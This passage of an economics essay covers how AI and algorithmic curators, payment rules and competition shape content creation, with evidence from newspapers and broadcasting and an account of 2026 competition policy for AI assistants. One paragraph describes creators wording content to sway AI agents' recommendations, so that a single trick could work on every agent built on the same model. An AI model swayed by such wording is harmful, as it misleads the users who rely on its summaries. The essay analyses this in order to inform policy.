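Two assumptions explain most of the difference between the models. Creators in the hopeful model cannot use tricks, so they can rise in the ranking only by suiting users better. They also earn more when a user is happier, whereas creators in the clickbait model earn the same from every user who sees their item.

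Yao and colleagues show how much the payment rule matters. If creators are paid by how many people see their content, almost all the potential satisfaction can be lost. Suppose 100 easygoing people get 0.01 each from any light clip, while 10 people want piano lessons worth 1 each and would watch nothing else. There are five creators, and only one can teach piano. If the platform pays per view, the pianist gets 20 views for a clip and 10 for a lesson, so the pianist makes a clip, and total satisfaction is 1 instead of 11. If it pays by satisfaction, a clip earns the pianist 0.2 and a lesson earns 10, so the pianist makes the lesson.

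Yao and colleagues call this second rule paying for "engagement", but they mean the user's actual benefit, so their guarantee doesn't cover a platform that pays for clicks. The guarantee would also weaken if a wellbeing curator used a biased measure, because creators could profit from the bias.

Even creators who are rewarded for satisfying users can crowd together if they don't know what users want. In a simulation by Yao, Liao and colleagues, five creators improved their content through trial and error, in small steps. One user had tastes close to everybody else's, and several creators got stuck serving that user while two other users had nothing that suited them. When the platform halved the reward for serving the popular user, creators moved toward the neglected users. The researchers also tried a related method for three weeks on the short-video platform, adjusting which creators' videos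 could reach underserved users. Engagement and content diversity both rose, though the researchers measured success by likes per view, not wellbeing.

A platform can also set a minimum quality standard. In the model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), this keeps out poor content because less able creators give up, but able creators do only enough to meet the standard. A curator with a large share of the audience can use thresholds and rewards more effectively, because creators have more to lose by ignoring its standards. The same influence lets it decide what kinds of work are worth making.

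### Three channels, one owner

All these models have one platform. Economists studying how the number of companies affects what they offer often start with Peter Steiner's 1952 analysis of broadcasting, which *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) summarizes. Suppose that, of 100 viewers, 70 will watch only drama, 20 only music and 10 only talks. Three rival channels each want the largest possible audience. If all three show drama, each gets about 23 viewers. A channel that switched to music would get only 20, so none does, and the 30 people who want music or talks have nothing to watch.

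A single company that owned all three channels would gain nothing from a second drama, which would only take viewers from the first. It would show one program of each kind and reach all 100 viewers. This owner wants an audience as much as the rivals do, so the variety comes from having a single owner, not from better motives.

Smaller audiences are eventually served as the number of competitors grows. *Broadcasting, advertising finance and the rationale for public broadcasting* (Anderson, Kind and Schjelderup, 2006) applies the same proportions to radio and finds that the second group gets a station once there are four, but the smallest is sure of one only when there are ten. Alternatively, one of three channels could be public and show music, since the two private ones would still serve everyone who wanted drama.

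In *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, Beebe (1977) questioned Steiner's assumption that people watch their favorite kind of program or nothing. Suppose the music and talks fans would watch drama if nothing better were on. A single owner can then reach all 100 viewers with one drama channel and has no reason to pay for anything else. Three rivals would also show only drama, with 33.3 viewers each. But if six rivals all showed drama, each would get only 16.7 viewers, so one would do better by showing music to 20. The table shows how many viewers get their first choice.

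| Market | Viewers watch only their first choice | Viewers also accept drama |
|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 70 | 70 |
| One owner, three channels | 100 | 70 |
| Six rivals | 90 | 90 |
| One owner, six channels | 100 | 70 |

So a single owner provides variety only if people would otherwise switch off. This is a concern if one commercial curator serves everyone, because people often keep scrolling through things they only half like. A single curator that aimed at people's wellbeing would still have a reason to offer music and talks, since people who put up with drama would benefit from them.

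Advertising can distort the choice further. Anderson and colleagues consider an audience in which 51% are in their twenties and prefer sitcoms, while 49% are older and prefer nature programs. If advertisers pay three times as much to reach a younger viewer, three commercial channels will all show sitcoms, because each earns slightly more from 17% of the audience than it would from all the older viewers. Nearly half the audience gets no nature program, however much it would have valued one.

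### Feeds without a limit on channels

A personalized feed can show drama to one person and music to another at the same moment, so a curator can serve 10 viewers without giving up 70. Steiner's reason for expecting rivals to neglect minorities therefore mostly doesn't apply to curators. It can still apply to program makers, because a program costs the same to produce whether 10 people watch it or 70.

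Suppose that 70 viewers want drama, 20 want music and 10 want talks, and that each program costs 6 to make and earns 1 per viewer. If creators can reach all 100 viewers, even the talks program covers its cost, because it earns 10. If the viewers are instead split evenly among ten curators that carry only their own exclusive programs, each curator has seven drama fans, two music fans and one talks fan. Only drama then covers its cost, so the market produces ten dramas and no music or talks. If creators can offer the same program through all ten curators, all three kinds of program still cover their costs.

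Variety may thus depend more on whether programs are exclusive to one curator than on how many curators there are. A program could reach the whole audience through a single curator, but also through ten curators that all carried the same programs. Even then, creators may have too little reason to serve people whom advertisers value less. A lack of channels no longer keeps a nature program from older viewers, but the program may still earn too little from advertising for anyone to make it.

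### When a second newspaper opens

Dividing an audience can also reduce how much each company spends on quality. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?* models commercial television and finds that broadcasters with more competitors may offer worse programs. Local newspapers provide empirical evidence, because gathering news costs about the same however many people read it.

Cagé (2017), in *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition*, followed 287 local daily newspapers in France from 1944 to 2014. She compared départements (the French equivalent of counties) where a new paper opened with similar ones where none did in the same years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the new papers opened, according to the abstract of the published study, Cagé (2019), *Media competition, information provision and political participation*. This makes it less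 likely that the new papers opened in places already changing.

When a new newspaper entered an area, existing papers lost nearly 20% of their circulation, 38% to 43% of their revenue, and 19% to 35% of their journalists. A paper with the average staff of 59 would lose between 11 and 21 journalists. The total number of journalists in the area did not rise. Some of those who left moved to the new paper, where they covered much the same events as their former colleagues.

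Cagé also studied what the papers printed between 2005 and 2012. An additional newspaper reduced hard news, such as reporting on public affairs, by 25% to 32% in each paper. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional paper, a small change but the opposite of what people usually expect from a wider choice of news.

The effects depended on how much readers had in common. Cagé found that newsrooms shrank by half in areas where people had similar preferences, but found little effect where preferences varied more. This fits Steiner's reasoning, since papers with similar readers compete for the same people with the same stories, while papers with different readers can each serve their own audience.

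*The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2011) used the openings and closings of American daily newspapers between 1869 and 2004 to estimate their effect on turnout. It found that one additional newspaper raised turnout in presidential and congressional elections by about 0.3 percentage points. Most of this effect came from the first newspaper in a market, and adding a second or third to compete with it had a significantly smaller effect.

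The Italian evidence is more favorable to competition. Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014), in *Meet the Press*, studied medium and large cities between 1993 and 2010 and found that new papers raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient. Papers that entered after the first also had these effects. British television news also improved after the BBC got a closely regulated rival.

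Differences among readers might explain part of this disagreement, but the studies also cover different periods, elections and kinds of place. Turnout is also an imperfect measure of good news coverage, since a paper could bring out voters by making them angry. The studies give good reason to want at least one local news source, but much weaker reason to expect each additional one to help.

Cagé does not recommend reducing competition, because competition protects the range of opinions in the press. She suggests letting some rival papers combine their business operations, and giving news organizations tax or nonprofit status that would help them pay for reporting. Similarly, people could choose among several AI curators without each curator having to pay for its own reporters.

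### Creators with several curators and AI readers

When several curators carry the same creators' work, the largest audiences have the most influence on how creators make it. Suppose ten curators each serve a tenth of the users, and nine rank by engagement and one by quality. A creator who makes a single version for all ten will add tricks if they raise engagement on the nine. The curator that ranks by quality can then only choose the least bad of what creators have made. Creators could make a separate version for it, which takes little work for a headline but a lot for a documentary.

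A single curator would have the opposite effect. Creators would have no other way to reach an audience, so they would have no audience to gain by using tricks if it ranked by quality, or by avoiding them if it ranked by engagement. The curator's goal would therefore matter more, for better or worse, than if the supply of content were fixed.

On platforms where users make the content, competition can change who contributes. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025), a platform can't set quality directly but affects it through how much advertising it shows. If too many ads drive away the users who care most about quality, the platform gets worse, and more of them leave. A platform with rivals therefore has a reason to show fewer ads, but people who stay on a declining platform may end up worse off than before.

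AI agents change which tricks are worth using. A flashy thumbnail may do little for an article that only an agent reads, while wording that makes the agent more likely to recommend it becomes valuable. Agencies already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers. In the clickbait model, users limit tricks by refusing to watch anything that isn't worth their time. A person who sees only the agent's summary can't easily do this, so the agent has to recognize the tricks. If many agents run on the same AI model, one trick could work on all of them.

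AI can also weaken the incentive to do original work. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) analyzes creators whose work improves what others produce with generative AI tools. A creator may then put in less effort and rely on other creators' work to keep quality acceptable.

Assistants that answer questions directly could create a similar problem. Suppose an article costs 5 to research and would earn 8 from visitors to the writer's website. If assistants answer most questions from the article and three-quarters of the visitors stop coming, it earns only 2, and nobody writes it. If the article is worth 20 to users in total, a single assistant that served all of them and aimed to benefit them would pay the writer the missing 3. If ten such assistants each served a tenth of the users, the article would be worth only 2 to each one's users, so none would pay the 3 alone. They would have to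 share the cost, and each would be better off if the others paid.

A single assistant would solve this problem but leave writers with only one buyer. That buyer could pay them barely enough to keep working, and reporting it didn't fund might not get done.

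## Whether several curators survive, and what law can do about it

Rival curators can restrain one another, or make up for one another's failures, only if several of them stay in business. A small company can now launch an AI assistant fairly easily by renting a model instead of training one, but finding and keeping a large audience is much harder.

### Who has the users

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), an opinion by France's competition authority. The figure comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks app and website use. Nolan (2026) gives the shares as 46.4% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini and about 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude.

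These are shares of users, not of revenue or time. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the measure as unique users across mobile apps and the web, so someone who rarely opens ChatGPT counts as much as someone who uses it all day. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in early 2026. Many people also use more than one assistant, so ChatGPT's 46.4% share doesn't mean that 46.4% of users rely on it alone.

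Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the squares. The three companies' shares give 0.30, and the rest of the market adds at most about 0.01 if none of the remaining companies is larger than Anthropic. Three companies of equal size would give 0.33, so the market is about as concentrated as one with slightly more than three equal competitors.

The same sum affects how well the market protects people when a curator fails. In the earlier example, where damage grew with the square of the share of people harmed, these market shares would give an expected damage of about 0.017, compared with 0.05 for one curator and 0.007 for ten independent ones.

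The ranking can still change. ChatGPT's share fell below half for the first time in March 2026, and the Autorité de la concurrence notes that OpenAI and Anthropic became large without controlling every stage of the business.

### What pulls users toward a few companies

An assistant with more users collects more questions, reactions and complaints, which its owner can use to improve it and attract still more users. Whether this leads to a monopoly depends on how strongly the extra data improves the product. A simple model with two assistants illustrates the difference:

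next year's ratio of users = (this year's ratio)^β

Suppose one assistant has 60% of users and the other 40%, a ratio of 1.5. If β is 1.5, the leader has 65% after a year and about 96% after five. If β is 0.5, the leader's share falls to 55% after a year and keeps moving toward 50%. An assistant's owner probably learns more from its first million conversations than from a later million, which makes a low β more plausible. ChatGPT's falling share also suggests that its large user base has not been enough to decide who wins the market. The Autorité says that assistants seem to lack the direct network effects of social media, since nobody gains immediately when a friend uses ChatGPT.

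An agent's memory of a person is harder for a competitor to match. Kapoor and colleagues expect leaving a general-purpose agent to be harder than leaving a website, because the agent may have spent years learning about its user. Suppose a person's current agent is worth 10 a year to them. A better rival would be worth only 8 in the first year, while it learned their habits, and 11 in each later year. Someone who switched would need three years to break even. If the person looked only one year ahead, the current agent's owner could let its value drop almost to 8 before losing them.

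Defaults give some companies an audience before users have compared assistants. Gemini can come preinstalled on Android, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta's assistant is available inside WhatsApp, which has 3 billion users. A built-in assistant often has easier access to a person's calendar, messages and documents than an outside one, so it may be more useful even if its model is worse. In June 2026, the European Commission ordered temporary measures to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants.

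The cost of frontier models, the most capable available, also limits how many companies can compete. Suppose a billion users each bring in $30 a year after running costs, and keeping a model at the frontier costs $10 billion a year. The total of $30 billion can then support at most three frontier models. If companies rent their models instead and each has other fixed costs of only $100 million a year, the same revenue could support up to 300 assistants, before paying rent on the models.

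Renting models is common. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models, and even Amazon's own shopping assistant relies partly on Claude. A market with 300 assistants could therefore depend on three suppliers, any of which could raise its price, change its model or withdraw it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off non-Americans from two of its most capable models, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

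Running an agent is expensive too. The Autorité cites research suggesting that agents' tasks can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as ordinary tasks. A company with profits from advertising or office software can give an agent away for longer than a startup can.

### Opening Android to other assistants

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission issued two binding decisions to Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the first decision aims to give rival AI services the same access to Android's features that Gemini has. It covers 11 features, including voice activation, information about what the user is doing, actions across apps, and AI models that run on the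 device. Sood (2026) explains in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that a user could eventually make ChatGPT the preferred assistant and call it up by voice.

Google has until July 2027 to give rivals this access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU over the future* (2026). BTW Media reports that most of the changes must be in Android 18 by August 1, 2027. In September 2026 Google said it had appealed, citing privacy (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data, open Android to*). An appeal to the EU's courts doesn't suspend an order unless a judge decides it should. The decisions carry no fine because they specify how Google must comply with the law and don't find that Google has broken it (PPC Land, 2026).

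The order removes a technical obstacle, but rivals still have to build the connections and persuade people to switch. Its effect also depends on how much Google can restrict access on security grounds. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels research institute Bruegel, called the April draft of the measures substantive and well targeted. But a legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer finds that the final version returns some control to Google, so the praise may not fully apply to it.

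An assistant that can read messages and act in a banking app can do a lot of damage if someone hijacks it. Experts told CNN, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, that opening the phones could endanger privacy and security, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main motive. Companies can also respond to the law by offering less. Apple, which blames the Digital Markets Act, has said that it will not launch its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU, so for now users of those devices there will have one fewer assistant.

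The second decision addresses Google's advantage in data by requiring it to give eligible search engines, including chatbots that search the web, anonymized records of what people searched for, what Google showed them and what they clicked. Recipients may use the records only to improve search. Google argues that the data could expose people's private searches. Removing rare searches would reduce that risk, but small competitors may have the least data of their own on those searches.

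Sharing data could also make competitors more alike. In the experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, systems trained on the same data more often failed the same people. If ten assistants all learned from the clicks of Google's users, they might all pick up those users' weakness for sensational headlines. The order may therefore add competitors whose judgments aren't fully independent.

### What happens when people have to choose

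The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed making people choose a search provider when they set up a new Android phone or the Chrome browser. AI assistants could appear on the list if they met certain search, technical and security criteria. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice* (2026) reports that users could not skip the choice at setup but could skip later annual reminders. As of late October 2026, the CMA had not confirmed any assistant as eligible, and a decision on the plan was expected by the end of the year.

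If more than 12 providers qualified, the screen would show the five most popular and seven chosen at random. If 20 qualified, each provider outside the top five would have about a 47% chance of appearing. Users could open a longer list to find the others. For the first six months, Google Play downloads would determine popularity. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, objects that this would favor AI apps that people download for other reasons. OpenAI wants assistants to qualify but objects to letting Google judge its competitors' applications. Google argues that assistants could push rival search engines off the screen.

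Evidence from search suggests that such screens often change little. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2023) studied measures against Google's default position on Android. Google's share of searches fell by less than one percentage point in Europe but by more than ten in Russia, where it faced a strong local competitor, Yandex. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment that required Google users to make an active choice of search engine. Microsoft's Bing gained only 1.1 percentage points.

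In the same experiment, researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks. Of the Google users who accepted, about a third preferred to keep using Bing afterward. This suggests that people who stay with Google on a choice screen may be relying on a poor impression of the alternatives. Trying the product may matter even more for assistants, because their answers are harder to judge from a name and a logo.

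DuckDuckGo says that its selection rate in France tripled once it reached the top five on a choice screen. That supports its claim that position matters, but a provider that reaches the top five has usually also become more popular, which could explain some of the increase. The tripled rate may also still be small. Regulators also have to check that the screen appears. From May 2011 to July 2012, Microsoft left a required browser choice screen out of a Windows update, and about 15 million people in the EU did not see it. The European Commission fined Microsoft €561 million.

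### Taking one's data elsewhere

Data portability, the ability to move personal data between services, could reduce what a user loses by leaving an agent. In the earlier example, a rival was worth 8 in its first year because it had to learn the user's habits. If the user could transfer enough of the old agent's memory to raise that to 10, they would lose nothing by switching in the first year and gain 1 in every later year.

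In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool for transferring a user's information from another assistant to Claude. The user gives the old assistant a request, written by Claude, for the information it has about them, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google released a similar tool in France around the start of May. The Autorité sees two main weaknesses: the old assistant's owner could instruct it to refuse such requests, and the tools help people who switch completely but not those who use several assistants side by side. The transfer also depends on the old assistant giving a full and accurate answer.

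EU data protection law gives people a right to move personal data they have provided to a company. But this right doesn't generally extend to what the company has inferred, such as an agent's estimate of when its user is likely to accept a higher price. Those inferences may account for much of an agent's usefulness. Requiring companies to hand them over would make switching easier, but it would also give the new company detailed information about how to influence the user.

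### Choosing a curator without leaving the platform

Middleware is third-party software that users can choose to filter or rank the content they see on a platform. It could let people change curators without losing touch with their friends. On the social network Bluesky, anyone can build a feed. When a user opens it, the feed's server sends Bluesky an ordered list of posts, which the app displays. A birdwatcher can choose a feed of bird photographs and keep the same account and contacts.

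*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf et al., 2024) reports around 40,000 such feeds, but that count reveals little about how many people have replaced the standard feed. Bluesky makes likes public but not reading, so outsiders can see which feeds people endorse but not how many people use them. One service, Skyfeed, hosted most of the feeds. Hosting a feed doesn't mean choosing its ranking rule, but a fault at Skyfeed could still affect thousands of feeds at once.

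Most large platforms don't offer this choice. Several of the experiments on re-ranking feeds relied on browser extensions, which generally can't change what people see in a phone app. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), the legal scholar Daphne Keller identifies other difficulties with middleware. Outside companies would have to process huge amounts of content and find a way to make money. Privacy is also a problem, because a user may let another company read everything in the feed, including friends-only posts by people who haven't agreed to it.

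Middleware also leaves the existing platform to decide which posts people can publish and what data outside rankers receive. The platform could keep paying creators for engagement, which would limit the posts available for a calmer ranking.

### Agents that represent their users

Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" that would act only for the person using them. Such an agent might run on the user's own device or on a private, encrypted cloud service. It could combine posts from several social networks into one feed, or let friends with different messaging apps share a group chat. Users could then leave a platform more easily.

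They call for three kinds of government support. The first is access to capable models and computing power that platform companies don't own, because a company that rents out its model can change its policy. The second is common technical standards. Credentials would identify who is responsible for an agent, open protocols would let agents communicate, and clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion. The third is market regulation to prevent platforms from shutting out users' agents, possibly by requiring platforms to provide a technical connection for them. In November 2025, for example, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its Comet agent from shopping on Amazon for users.

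Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, and that earlier attempts to decentralize digital services have often failed. They also acknowledge that a company that starts by serving users may give in to the same financial temptations as its competitors. They reply that agents have a better chance than earlier alternatives because they can work across existing platforms, so a user doesn't have to persuade friends to move. This is a good answer to the problem that caused many rival social networks to fail, but it doesn't stop a successful agent company from later putting profit ahead of its users. A legal duty of loyalty, with penalties for breaking it, would address that risk more directly.

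The clearinghouses could also become powerful. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they would turn into new platforms, because each would have only one job. But a body that decides which agents may do business can exclude competitors even if that is its only job. Kapoor and colleagues compare clearinghouses to online payment systems, an industry that a few companies dominate.

The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, also warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. The institute has long favored breaking up dominant companies and requiring them to treat dependent businesses equally. Applied to agents, a breakup would separate the company that makes an assistant from the one that controls the phone, and equal treatment would prevent a phone maker from giving its own assistant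 better access than rival assistants get.

The institute's European branch has published a letter in which ten civil society organizations ask competition authorities to investigate Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a website that distributes open AI models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) puts the price at $12.93 billion. The organizations fear that Nvidia could steer developers toward its own chips, though Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to other companies' hardware. European regulators would not normally review the purchase, because Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million is below the usual threshold.

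Breaking up a company removes its reason to favor its own assistant, whereas an access rule leaves the motive in place and needs continual supervision. But a breakup can destroy useful connections between products, and even a successful one would not make the separate companies care about users' wellbeing. Opponents of antitrust intervention also fear that it would slow innovation. American courts have been cautious. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or show choice screens, but barred exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and Gemini.

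### A floor under competition

Governments can leave the number of competing curators to the market and hold them all to the same minimum rules. In the example of the two apps, sending late-night alerts gained an app at most 2, whatever its rival did, so an expected fine of more than 2 would leave it worse off for sending them. If the regulator caught only one violation in ten, the fine would have to be more than 20.

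Such a rule protects companies that want to treat users well, since competitors can no longer gain by behaving worse in that way. It also leaves companies free to offer different rankings, unlike an official wellbeing curator that everyone has to use. For example, one company could follow users' stated wishes while another emphasized reliable news.

Some laws already limit feeds and notifications for children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts "addictive feeds" for minors and bars social media services from notifying them overnight or during school hours without a parent's consent. In September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of the law to stand while a challenge continued. New York's SAFE for Kids Act has similar limits on feeds and overnight notifications, which take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Both laws define an addictive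 feed mainly by whether it uses personal data to select content. A feed that used a child's data to promote their wellbeing could therefore count as addictive, while an unpersonalized feed of gripping videos might not.

Assistants have begun to face rules of their own. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Users can ignore the reminder, and this rule doesn't require companies to make their chatbots less tempting.

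European law is broader. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender. The EU's AI Act also bans certain manipulative AI practices that cause significant harm, but that ban probably wouldn't cover a feed that wastes an hour of someone's evening.

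A legal floor works best for a feature that regulators can define and observe, such as a notification at 3 a.m. A broad rule such as "do not be addictive" is much harder to enforce, because the same feature can make a service both more useful and harder to stop using. Companies can also get around a specific rule by switching to tactics it doesn't cover. If a law banned infinite scroll, an agent could still prolong a conversation by ending every answer with a tempting question.

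A mistaken rule would affect every provider at once. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, users became more anxious and depressed when a browser extension hid toxic posts, even though hiding them sounds like a safe minimum. If every platform had been required to hide such posts, there would have been no unaffected competitor for comparison. Trying a rule on a random group of users first, and giving it an expiry date, would make such errors easier to find and correct.

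Compliance costs can also reduce the number of competitors. A rule that costs each company $5 million a year costs half a cent per user for a company with a billion users and 50 cents per user for one with 10 million. Several companies told the Autorité that the cost of regulation was high and could favor established providers. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, but then a small app could attract children with features that its larger competitors had to remove.

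### When rivals want to agree

Companies could try to agree on a minimum standard themselves, and a joint cap on addictiveness can raise their profits. But antitrust law restricts agreements among rivals, because such agreements can also raise prices or keep newcomers out. Good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

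A closer precedent is the National Association of Broadcasters' television code, which limited how many minutes of advertising its members showed per hour. Viewers saw fewer advertisements, but advertisers had less time to buy and might have to pay more for it. The Justice Department sued in 1979, and the association gave up its advertising rules in 1982 after a court ruled against one of them. An agreement among AI companies to make their services less absorbing could face the same complaint, since it would leave advertisers with less attention to buy.

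Congress can make exceptions to antitrust law. In 1990 it gave the television industry three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence. The exemption covered only that subject and did not permit boycotts. A similar exemption might let AI companies agree not to send children notifications at night, while still competing on price, features and the quality of their answers.

AI companies sought a much broader exemption in 2026. They approached Congress and federal regulators about protection from antitrust liability, for the stated purpose of coordinating a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted to protect their position from competitors. An agreement to limit addictive feeds or notifications is of a different kind, and the administration's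 response doesn't settle how it would treat one.

Officials have not ruled out all cooperation. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether they were a problem. The EU antitrust chief's view that competition mitigates risk is in tension with any plan for the leading companies to slow down together.

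A jointly set minimum can also turn into a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel emissions beyond what the law required, although they had the technology. AI companies that agreed on the least they would do for users' wellbeing might also agree to do no more. A legislature can avoid this by setting the minimum itself and leaving every company free to exceed it. Companies can generally lobby together for such a law without an antitrust exemption, though the largest ones would have reason to ask for rules that their smaller competitors can't afford.
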